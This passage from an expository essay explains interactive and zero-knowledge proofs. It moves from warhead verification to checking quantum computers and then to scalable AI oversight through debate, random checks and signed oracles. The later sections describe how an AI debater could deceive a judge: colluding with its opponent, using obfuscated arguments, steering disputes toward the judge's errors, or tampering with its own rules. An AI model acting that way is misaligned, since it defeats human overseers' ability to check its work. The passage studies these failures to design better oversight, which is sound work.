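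2. With the inspector out of the room, the host preloads one set of detectors for each item, including the reference.
3. The inspector chooses the angle and the neutron energy, and decides at random which set goes behind which item.
4. They expose every item to the same dose of neutrons. The inspector accepts if every detector shows about 1,000.

Suppose the host presents a dummy that lets 900 neutrons through. Detectors preloaded with 100 counts would bring its total to 1,000, the same as the reference item gives with a preload of 400. But if the inspector swaps the two sets of detectors, the reference gives 700 and the dummy 1,300. With two items, the host escapes detection half the time, and five rounds with fresh detectors reduce this to about 3 per cent.

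If the items match, the inspector sees only numbers close to 1,000, which a random number generator could have produced. The reading is therefore zero-knowledge, provided the random fluctuations also reveal nothing. If the host could set the preload to exactly 400 every time, only the other 600 counts would vary. The total would then typically fluctuate by about 24 instead of 32, and after many readings the inspector could work out the 600. The host therefore uses neutrons for the preload as well, so that the 400 also varies at random and the total fluctuates as it would with no object there.

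### A test with metal cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets, which can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles remain, so the host can preload a tube by exposing it to neutrons in advance. The tubes also have no electronics to tamper with.

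Two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood stood in for the warhead. Seven detectors behind them should each have ended up with about 1,190 bubbles over ten exposures. The table shows the probability that an identical item would deviate from a uniform reading at least as much as each test item did.

| Test item | Probability |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.47 |
| Left and right sides swapped | below $10^{-16}$ |
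| One steel cube added | below $10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube removed | $3\times10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 0.013 |

The first three changes were obvious. An inspector who rejects anything below 5 per cent would also catch the last one, but would reject one genuine item in twenty. With a limit of 1 per cent, the altered item would pass. More neutrons or repeated tests would better distinguish altered items from genuine ones.

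Philippe and colleagues also calculate the risk when the inspector compares several items with the reference. With ten items in all, the host's best strategy is to present nine dummies and preload nine sets to match them. The one correct set lands behind the reference with probability 1/10. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the inspector might overlook with probability 0.1, for example. The host then escapes with probability

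$$\frac1{10}+\frac9{10}\times 0.1=0.19,$$

and a second independent inspection cuts this to below 4 per cent.

The experiment used only one angle, one neutron energy, and no nuclear material. In the 2012 simulations, which assumed a different kind of detector, the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified warhead core was clearly visible.

Physical tests can also go wrong in ways that reveal the secret. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that if the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show only the preload, a negative image of the warhead. A slightly misplaced warhead would reveal some of its edges. Repeating the test is also slow, because each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours.

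### What the inspector has to take on trust

**The reference must be genuine.** Marleau and colleagues note that all the items could match and still be equivalent to "an empty container". If the reference is a dummy, identical dummies will pass every time, so an inspector who begins with a 2 per cent doubt about the reference will still have it after a hundred perfect matches. Glaser accepts this requirement, saying in an article from Princeton University that "you just need to know that one warhead is good". The inspector could pick a missile in service and take the reference from it, because a country would be unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. But the protocol can't test that judgement about how countries behave.

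The detectors must work, so Philippe and colleagues let the inspector choose which ones to use and take others home to test. After the inspection, the host clears some of the used detectors and exposes them again to confirm that they still respond. Both sides monitor the neutron source with their own instruments. But the inspector can't examine a preloaded detector before use, because that would reveal the preload.

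**No one can be allowed to swap the objects.** Seals, guards and cameras have to establish that the reference is the one the inspector chose, and that the item sent for destruction is the one that passed. Every later inspection needs the same reference, so this protection may have to last for years. Princeton University (2016) listed questions that were still open after the experiment, including custody of the detectors, confirmation of the target warhead, and whether it is safe to fire neutrons at real warheads.

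The two countries might also want to convince others that the inspection succeeded. A page of readings near 1,000 can't do this, because anyone could have written it. Other countries would have to send their own inspectors or trust the ones who were there.

### Questioning a quantum computer

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination, or superposition, of 0 and 1. Describing the state of 500 qubits can take $2^{500}$ numbers, more than there are particles in the visible universe. In *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?*, Aharonov and Vazirani (2012) argue that this is a problem for science as well as for computing. Scientists usually test a theory by predicting the result of an experiment, but nobody can calculate the prediction for large quantum systems.

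Factoring is an exception, because anyone can check a quantum computer's factors by multiplying them, without having predicted them. Aharonov and Vazirani propose extending this to *interactive experiments*, in which the scientist asks a quantum system a series of random questions and checks that the answers are consistent. Sum-check can verify any quantum calculation with a yes-or-no answer, but its prover has to solve counting problems that are probably too hard even for a quantum computer. In an earlier protocol by Aharonov, Ben-Or and Eban, a quantum computer can act as the prover, but the verifier needs three trusted qubits of its own.

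Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, removed the need for trusted qubits. Her method uses functions that give the same output for two different inputs, a pair known as a *claw*. For example, 2 and 7 both square to 4 modulo 15. With large numbers, finding a claw is as hard as factoring, but it is easy for a verifier who chose the prime factors.

A quantum computer can square all the numbers from 0 to 7 in superposition, take the remainder after dividing by 15, and measure only the result. If the result is 4, the computer holds a superposition of 2 and 7. One kind of measurement gives either 2 or 7 at random. Another gives an equation that involves both numbers without revealing either. Each measurement destroys the superposition, so the computer can give either answer but not both. If an ordinary program could give either answer, anyone could get one, reset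 the program to the moment before it answered, and get the other. For suitable functions, getting both answers is as hard as breaking a code.

In Mahadev's protocol, the verifier first turns the claim about the calculation into a claim that a state of many qubits has low energy. It could estimate this energy with a trusted device that measures each qubit in one of two ways. The protocol forces the untrusted quantum computer to act as that device:

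1. The verifier sends a function for each qubit and keeps a secret key that lets it invert the function. Some functions have claws and others don't, depending on which measurement the verifier wants, but the prover can't tell them apart.
2. The prover links each qubit to its function's inputs and sends the outputs, which commit it to a state.
3. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, it asks for inputs that give those outputs, to test the commitment. On tails, it asks for measurements, decodes them with its secret keys and checks the energy.

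According to *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019), a single run has a soundness error of about 3/4, so it takes 48 runs in a row to reduce the error to about one in a million.

This is an argument rather than a proof, because a prover who could find the claws could cheat. A large quantum computer could factor large numbers, so Mahadev relies instead on the difficulty of *learning with errors*, the problem of finding secret numbers from linear equations that contain small random errors. Gaussian elimination would solve the equations if they had no errors. Researchers believe that the errors make the problem take too long even for quantum computers, but nobody has proved it.

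Mahadev's protocol verifies yes-or-no answers. If the user wants a random sample or a quantum state they can keep using, testing it may destroy it. An earlier method had the prover prepare many copies and tested all but one, so with 1,000 copies a bad one could still escape about once in 1,000 attempts. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) shows how to test a state without destroying it. To stop the prover from swapping the state after it passes the test, the same problem as with the warhead, the protocol authenticates the stored state between calculations, again assuming that learning with errors is hard. An inspector can't use this method on a warhead, because nobody can encrypt a physical object.

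### What experiments had achieved by 2026

*Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements* (Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiments with the two questions about a claw, using up to 11 qubits. In one version, the score was the success rate on the first question plus twice the success rate on the second. An ordinary program that always answers the first correctly and guesses the second scores $1+2\times\frac12=2$, and for large problems no efficient ordinary program should do noticeably better. The quantum computer scored above 2 every time. In a second version, based on factoring, it beat the limit for ordinary programs for every number except 21.

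An ordinary computer could easily have found the claws in problems this small and passed the test. Zhu and colleagues estimated that a convincing test would need about 1,600 qubits. They had also programmed the verifier's choices into the control system beforehand, which was fine for a demonstration but would be unsafe with a dishonest prover.

Larger experiments have usually not used this kind of verification. In many, the quantum computer produces random samples that an ordinary computer supposedly can't, and researchers estimate the samples' quality from smaller cases that an ordinary computer can still simulate. *The NISQ Trap* (2026) criticises a similar gap in the Quantum Echoes experiment of October 2025, whose team checked results exactly only up to 40 qubits but claimed an advantage at 65.

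In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced an experiment meant to do something ordinary computers can't and still give trustworthy results (IBM, 2026). The researchers began with a circuit that ordinary computers can simulate, so they could measure how accurately the hardware ran it. They then made the circuit harder to simulate by adding operations called T gates, but only where the gates wouldn't disturb the built-in error checks.

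Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, report that others soon calculated the exact probabilities of all the samples from the first circuit with T gates. Qiu and colleagues reproduced the two remaining experiments on eight graphics processors, with better samples and in no more time. For a circuit with 64 qubits, they certified a fidelity (closeness to the ideal state) of at least 0.908, compared with 0.349 for the quantum hardware. The error checks had made the simulation easier because they left few places for T gates early in the circuit, where T gates add most to the difficulty. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers. Qiu and colleagues don't think every verifiable experiment must have this weakness. Their result refutes the claim that ordinary computers couldn't keep up, but it doesn't affect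 the hardware's certified accuracy.

Other experiments avoid unproven assumptions about what is hard to compute, but they test narrower claims. *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources* (2025) describes a task that was performed with 12 qubits but would provably require at least 62 bits of classical memory. This is strong evidence that the device used quantum effects, but a customer can't use it to check the device's answer to some other problem.

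### Testing quantum mechanics itself

Aharonov and Vazirani want to use interactive experiments to test whether quantum mechanics still holds for large, complex systems. They acknowledge that a device may fail because the theory is wrong or because someone set up the device incorrectly. Interpreting a pass also requires assumptions. Their 2012 version assumes that the three trusted qubits obey quantum mechanics and that the theory's general framework describes the whole device. Mahadev's protocol needs no trusted qubits, but it assumes that the device can't solve learning with errors. If large systems follow some unknown theory instead, nobody knows what they can compute. Passing would still be impressive evidence for quantum mechanics, because it is hard to see how else a device could give the right answers.

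They also ask whether the approach could help test other complex systems. It seems less promising there, because the experimenter must run many related tests on the same kind of system. A quantum computer will run any circuit it receives, but nobody can rerun the Earth's climate with randomly chosen changes.

### From measurements to the world

Suppose a quantum computer calculates that a new drug molecule will bind to a protein, and the calculation passes Mahadev's protocol. The verifier can be almost certain that the circuit gives this answer. But if a laboratory measured the protein's shape incorrectly, the drug may still fail. An interactive proof can show only that a conclusion follows from certain measurements, so someone has to check the measurements separately, by calibrating instruments, guarding samples or having another laboratory repeat the work.

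The same limit applies to later work on warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that lets countries commit to secret records of their warheads and prove in zero knowledge that the records comply with a treaty. Suppose the treaty allows 1,000 warheads and a country has 1,200 but records only 950. Its proof that the records contain no more than 1,000 would be valid. Inspectors could visit the recorded sites and find all 950 warheads there. To find the other 250, they would have to search places that aren't in the records.

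## A contract too long to read: claims that rest on human judgement

Somebody who knows the law has to read a contract clause to decide whether it is acceptable, because no instrument can measure that the way an inspector can measure a warhead. This becomes a problem once language models can draft contracts faster than lawyers can read them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses this example and points out that skimming is risky, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

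Someone claims that a certain expert would accept all 1,024 passages of a contract, but the expert has time to read only a few. Theorists model such an expert as an oracle, which receives a passage and any other text the passage depends on, and answers "acceptable" or "not acceptable".

### Why sum-check fails here

Sum-check was designed for counts, and the claim is that the number of unacceptable passages is zero. The two parties could number the passages with ten bits and begin, but they could not finish. The verifier's last step needs a value at a random point, where the first bit might be 83, and the expert can't provide it because no passage has that number. The sealed device had the same limitation, since it could test a formula's solutions but accepted only zeros and ones.

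A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize and, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, neither does the PCP theorem.

A cleverer protocol wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose the expert would accept all 1,024 passages, and an honest prover convinces a verifier that asks the expert about ten of them. At least one passage, say number 617, then has at most a 1 per cent chance of being checked. Now replace the expert with one who rejects passage 617 but agrees on everything else. This makes the claim false, but a dishonest prover can send the same messages the honest one would have sent, by pretending that the expert accepts passage 617. The verifier will notice only if it asks about that passage, so it accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one. To be safe, it has to ask about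 a large share of the contract.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove a limit of this kind for oracles that give random answers. For every running time $t$, there is a calculation of about $t$ steps that no verifier can check by asking the oracle far fewer than $t$ questions. This holds even if the verifier can interact with the prover and cheating provers are assumed to have limited computing power.

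Human experts don't answer at random. A lawyer who rejects one clause will probably reject a similar one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts with human judges, but any shortcut must rely on an assumption about the judge, the calculation or the provers.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) adds a second prover who argues the opposite. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. With perfect play, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way.

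Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result relativizes. A quantified formula is already a game, as in the chess example. One debater chooses the values after "there is", the other chooses those after "for all", and the judge checks the single case that remains. All the values are zeros and ones, so the judge never has to ask an expert about a passage that has a number like 83 in place of a bit.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used a classifier as the judge and let it see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate between two agents raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

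The drawback of the theorem is that perfect play may take exponential time, even for the honest side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed debates that an honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes. For the contract, the debate runs like this:

1. The first debater writes out the whole calculation, including the expert's verdict on each passage and the conclusion that all are acceptable.
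2. The opponent names one step that it considers wrong, and the earlier text on which that step depends.
3. The verifier checks this step and nothing else. If the step is a verdict, the human expert reads the passage.
4. The first debater wins if the step is right, and the opponent wins if it is wrong.

If the contract is sound, the expert will accept whichever passage the opponent names. If passage 617 is bad, an honest opponent will name it. One human judgement is enough, whether the contract has a thousand passages or ten million. A random check of the conference schedule had only a 1 in 50 chance of finding its one conflict. Here the opponent does the searching, and the human only has to judge the passage it names.

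The verifier doesn't read the full calculation. It can question separate copies of a debater that don't see one another's answers, which forces the debater to give consistent answers. Another protocol, which needs no copies, repeatedly halves the disputed part of the calculation, like the two-prover method for checking sums. Twenty halvings reduce a million steps to one. For a calculation of $T$ steps, the honest side needs about $T\log T$ steps, even against an opponent with unlimited time.

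### What debate assumes

The expert's single judgement is enough only if one of the systems objects to the right passage. If both systems act to get the contract approved, passage 617 goes through. Training them on a zero-sum game gives each an incentive to object, but they may not learn to play well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four claims that a developer would have to defend, the first being that training has come close to a global equilibrium of the game.

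Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, add that the two systems must have equal abilities and that one must be truthful. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds even against a stronger liar, but it assumes that the honest debater can predict the expert's verdict on every passage. Humans judge only during training. After that, users trust an answer as long as the opponent raises no objection.

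Arguments whose flaw nobody can find are a harder problem. A dishonest debater could multiply two large primes to get a 600-digit number $N$, then claim that $N$ is prime because no number in the lower half of the possible divisors divides it and none in the upper half does either. It defends the claim about each half by splitting that half again, and so on. The opponent can use Rabin's test to find out that $N$ isn't prime, so it knows that one of these statements is false, but it would have to factor $N$ to find which one. If it guesses at each split, it will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement, and lose.

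In this example the opponent could win by showing the judge a witness. In a long legal or scientific argument, the opponent may have no such test and know only that the conclusion is implausible. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano studied this difficulty in 2020 and called it the *obfuscated arguments* problem. The efficient debates avoid it by requiring the first debater to write out every step, so that an honest opponent has time to go through them all. They therefore cover only arguments that a patient human could in principle check from beginning to end.

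In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover–estimator debate*, in which the opponent estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be right and no longer has to locate the flaw. The prover then has to dispute one of the estimates. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the method requires a stability assumption that small changes in these probabilities don't alter the result.

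The contract seems a poor fit for that assumption. If the estimated chance that each passage is acceptable drops from 100 to 99.9 per cent, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,024 are acceptable drops to 36 per cent. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as further open problems that the new debate does not allow for counterarguments and that the honest prover must estimate probabilities accurately to know which part to pursue.

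### One prover and random checks

Chen and colleagues replace the opponent with the assumption that the calculation is *robust*, meaning that its outcome stays the same if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong.

A review of research is a good example. Suppose a model reviews 10,000 studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. An expert would have to judge whether each study is sound, and a long statistical calculation then combines the sound ones. Suppose also that the conclusion would survive if any 1 per cent of the verdicts changed. The check works as follows:

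1. The prover writes down every question with the expert's supposed answer, and commits to the list with a hash tree.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the calculation, given these answers, leads to the claimed conclusion.
3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, here 200, and the prover opens them.
4. The human expert answers those 200 questions, and the verifier rejects if any answer differs.

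The conclusion is right if at most 1 per cent of the answers on the list are false. If more are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent. With 459 checks, that chance falls below 1 per cent. These numbers would be the same for ten million studies.

In some calculations, each question depends on earlier answers, so one false answer can change everything that follows. The definition of robustness allows for this by letting the later questions change too. The protocol uses hashing, so it is an argument rather than a proof, meaning that it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. A second version is sound against all provers, but it needs more judgements when the questions build on one another in many layers.

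Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every single answer isn't worth much. That is reasonable for the caffeine review, but a contract can fail because of one clause. If only one of the 1,024 passages is bad, a single wrong verdict on it makes the whole contract look acceptable, and checking 459 random passages would miss it more than half the time.

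They suggest that redundancy could make such tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This is of limited help with the contract. If 101 lawyers judge each passage and all of them agree, a cheat must falsify 51 of the 103,424 answers to hide one bad passage. The calculation is then robust to about one wrong answer in 2,000, so the verifier needs some 4,100 judgements. That is far fewer than 103,424, but four times as many as one lawyer would make by reading the whole contract.

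### Oracles with structure, and oracles that sign

In another of their protocols, the verifier asks the oracle only one question. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, so that it has meaningful answers at points like 83 as well as at 0 and 1. The prover commits to a polynomial $G$ that lists the questions and a polynomial $F$ that lists the answers. The verifier picks a random point $u$, asks the oracle the question $G(u)$ and compares the reply with $F(u)$. If any answer on the list is false, the reply differs from $F(u)$ at almost every $u$. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of size $2^{128}$, the probability that they match at a random point is below $10^{-30}$.

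No lawyer could answer $G(u)$, which is a mixture of a million questions. It can be calculated from a database, because there is a standard way to extend any table of zeros and ones to a polynomial. But the verifier must be able to trust the result, and calculating it generally means reading the whole table.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, propose that the oracle sign its answers. If a law firm digitally signs each verdict, the prover can prove that it holds 1,024 signed approvals, and the verifier doesn't have to ask anyone. The lawyers still have to read every passage, but only once for all future verifiers. Those verifiers must trust the firm to sign only genuine verdicts and to keep its key safe.

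Signatures also make it possible to keep the data secret. For example, an employer may need to know whether someone is fit to work at heights, but shouldn't see the medical records on which a physician's judgement rests. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures, no zero-knowledge method works for every calculation with an oracle, even if the prover and the verifier may both take much longer than the calculation itself. For instance, asking a laboratory about a secret molecule means revealing the molecule. Debate doesn't solve this problem, because if both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the verifier.

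### The judge as the standard of correctness

All these protocols establish what the expert would say. If the expert would accept a clause that a court later strikes down, the claim "the expert would accept every passage" is still true, and the protocol has worked. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate assumption, meaning that human answers must reward correct results reliably enough on the questions that reach the judges.

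The questions that reach the human judge may be unusual. An expert who is wrong about one in a thousand ordinary clauses seems dependable, but a debater who knows which clauses those are can steer every dispute towards them. Asking more experts doesn't help if they all learned the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with a judge who is wrong about some questions.

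If 75 of 100 experts think that a study has a serious flaw, the oracle has no single answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let it answer as a randomly chosen expert would. In their version of the caffeine review, the first debater states how likely an expert is to call the study flawed, say 75 per cent. If the opponent disputes this, the verifier asks a sample of experts, and the first debater wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75 per cent. Winning therefore depends on predicting the experts' judgement correctly, whether or not the study is flawed.

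The final result must not be too sensitive to small errors in these shares. An average meets this condition, but a result that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd does not, because changing a single answer reverses it. If an error of $\delta$ in the shares can change the probability of the final result by at most $K\delta$, the number of judgements needed grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the calculation. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute still takes about 20 million judgements even for $K=1$, though the Lean version uses different constants.

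A split among experts on a factual question is evidence about how uncertain the answer is, but a split on a question of value may be a real disagreement that no further evidence would end. If 80 per cent of landlords and 20 per cent of tenants find a rent clause fair, a protocol can confirm both figures, but somebody still has to decide whose opinions count and whether a majority of them is enough.

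**Questions the judge can't grasp.** Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their approach with training a program to play Go. No human can tell the best programs which move to make, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won. A contract has no final score, so the protocols divide the question into steps that a person can judge. This works if the fault lies in one passage, but less well if every passage is harmless alone and the contract as a whole shifts all the risk to one side. The debaters would have to explain that problem in small steps, and a person might accept each step without understanding what they show together.

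The model treats an expert's answer as correct even when the expert doesn't understand the question. The verifier must also know which calculation the prover is supposed to carry out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks that the verifier can't describe, which may include many of the tasks people most want a more capable system to do.

**Choosing a measure of fairness.** A bank wants to show that its lending model is fair to two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B 30 would. The table compares three rules, assuming that the bank knows who would repay.

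| Rule | Loans in A and B | Repayers who get a loan in A and B | Repayers refused | Loans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone who would repay | 60 and 30 | 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Lend to 45 in each group, safest first | 45 and 45 | 75% and 100% | 15 | 15 |
| Lend to 45 in each group, with equal chances for repayers | 45 and 45 | 67% and 67% | 30 | 30 |

The first rule gives equal chances to people who would repay, but lends to twice as many people in group A. The second lends equally to both groups, but refuses a quarter of the people in A who would repay. The third meets both measures, but leads to more refusals and more failed loans.

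An interactive proof can certify any entry in this table. Chiesa and colleagues mention OATH, a system that certifies the fairness of decisions while keeping the model and the users' data private. This is possible because somebody has already specified the audit as an ordinary computation. Deciding which column the bank should equalise is a different kind of question. A debate could show which measure a judge would choose after hearing the arguments. Someone who believes that fairness is simply whatever informed people would agree on might accept that choice as an answer, provided the judges are informed enough. Others will say that the judge might choose wrongly, and no protocol here can settle whether the choice is right.

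### Ethics as arithmetic

Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, is more optimistic. Carlson expects each generation of AI to be far more capable than the one before, and regards interactive proofs as the natural way for a weaker party to check a stronger one. People could test a system's "behaviour control system", including its ethical rules, until the chance of deception is as low as $2^{-100}$, and each generation would then test the next.

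One of Carlson's methods assigns a prime number to every axiom or rule and gives each behaviour the product of the primes that lead to it. In his example of a household robot, 2 and 3 stand for steps in its decision procedure, and 31 stands for the question "Is task ethical?" The path to the ethical test has the number $2\times3\times3\times31=558$. Since 558 is divisible by 31, the verifier can tell that the path includes the test. A behaviour whose number shares no factor with the permitted primes doesn't follow from the rules, so it may be unsafe.

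The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that the robot reached a box labelled "Is task ethical?" The difficult part is answering that question, and the program inside the box might always answer yes. Multiplication also loses the order of the steps, as Carlson acknowledges. This doesn't affect the test for prime factors, but it means that a robot that acts before checking whether the task is ethical gets the same number as one that checks first.

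A hundred rounds reduce the chance of passing a bad system to $2^{-100}$ only if each round exposes a bad system at least half the time. Carlson proposes testing randomly chosen behaviours, but a hundred random tests will almost certainly miss misbehaviour that occurs in one situation in a billion. A PCP would spread the error over many places, but only after someone had written down exactly what counts as an error.

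Carlson's proposal is strongest for checks that don't depend on the ethical content of the rules. To find out whether a system has tampered with its rules, the verifier can compare the system's copy with a stored original. For a restricted type of program, both copies can be converted into polynomials, and the verifier compares their values at random points, much as in sum-check. This can reveal that a rule has changed, but not whether the original rule was good. As with the warhead, the verifier also needs some assurance that the copy it tests is the one in use.

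The paper acknowledges that its test for ethical behaviour assumes someone can describe the ethical axioms precisely, "which they cannot in general at present". The rest of its argument depends on this assumption. If nobody can ever describe them, Carlson writes, testing may still make unethical behaviour less likely but won't prove safety. This claim is weaker than the title suggests but more plausible, because tests against a list of known dangers can be useful without a complete theory of ethics.

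Carlson also tries to supply the missing definition by dividing all interactions into voluntary, non-fraudulent transactions and those that force someone's values on others. On this view, enforcing the first kind would solve value alignment "in principle". But a tenant may sign a harsh lease because no other flat is available. A verifier could not check whether that transaction was voluntary until somebody decided what "voluntary" means in such a case, and people who have read the same lease disagree about that.
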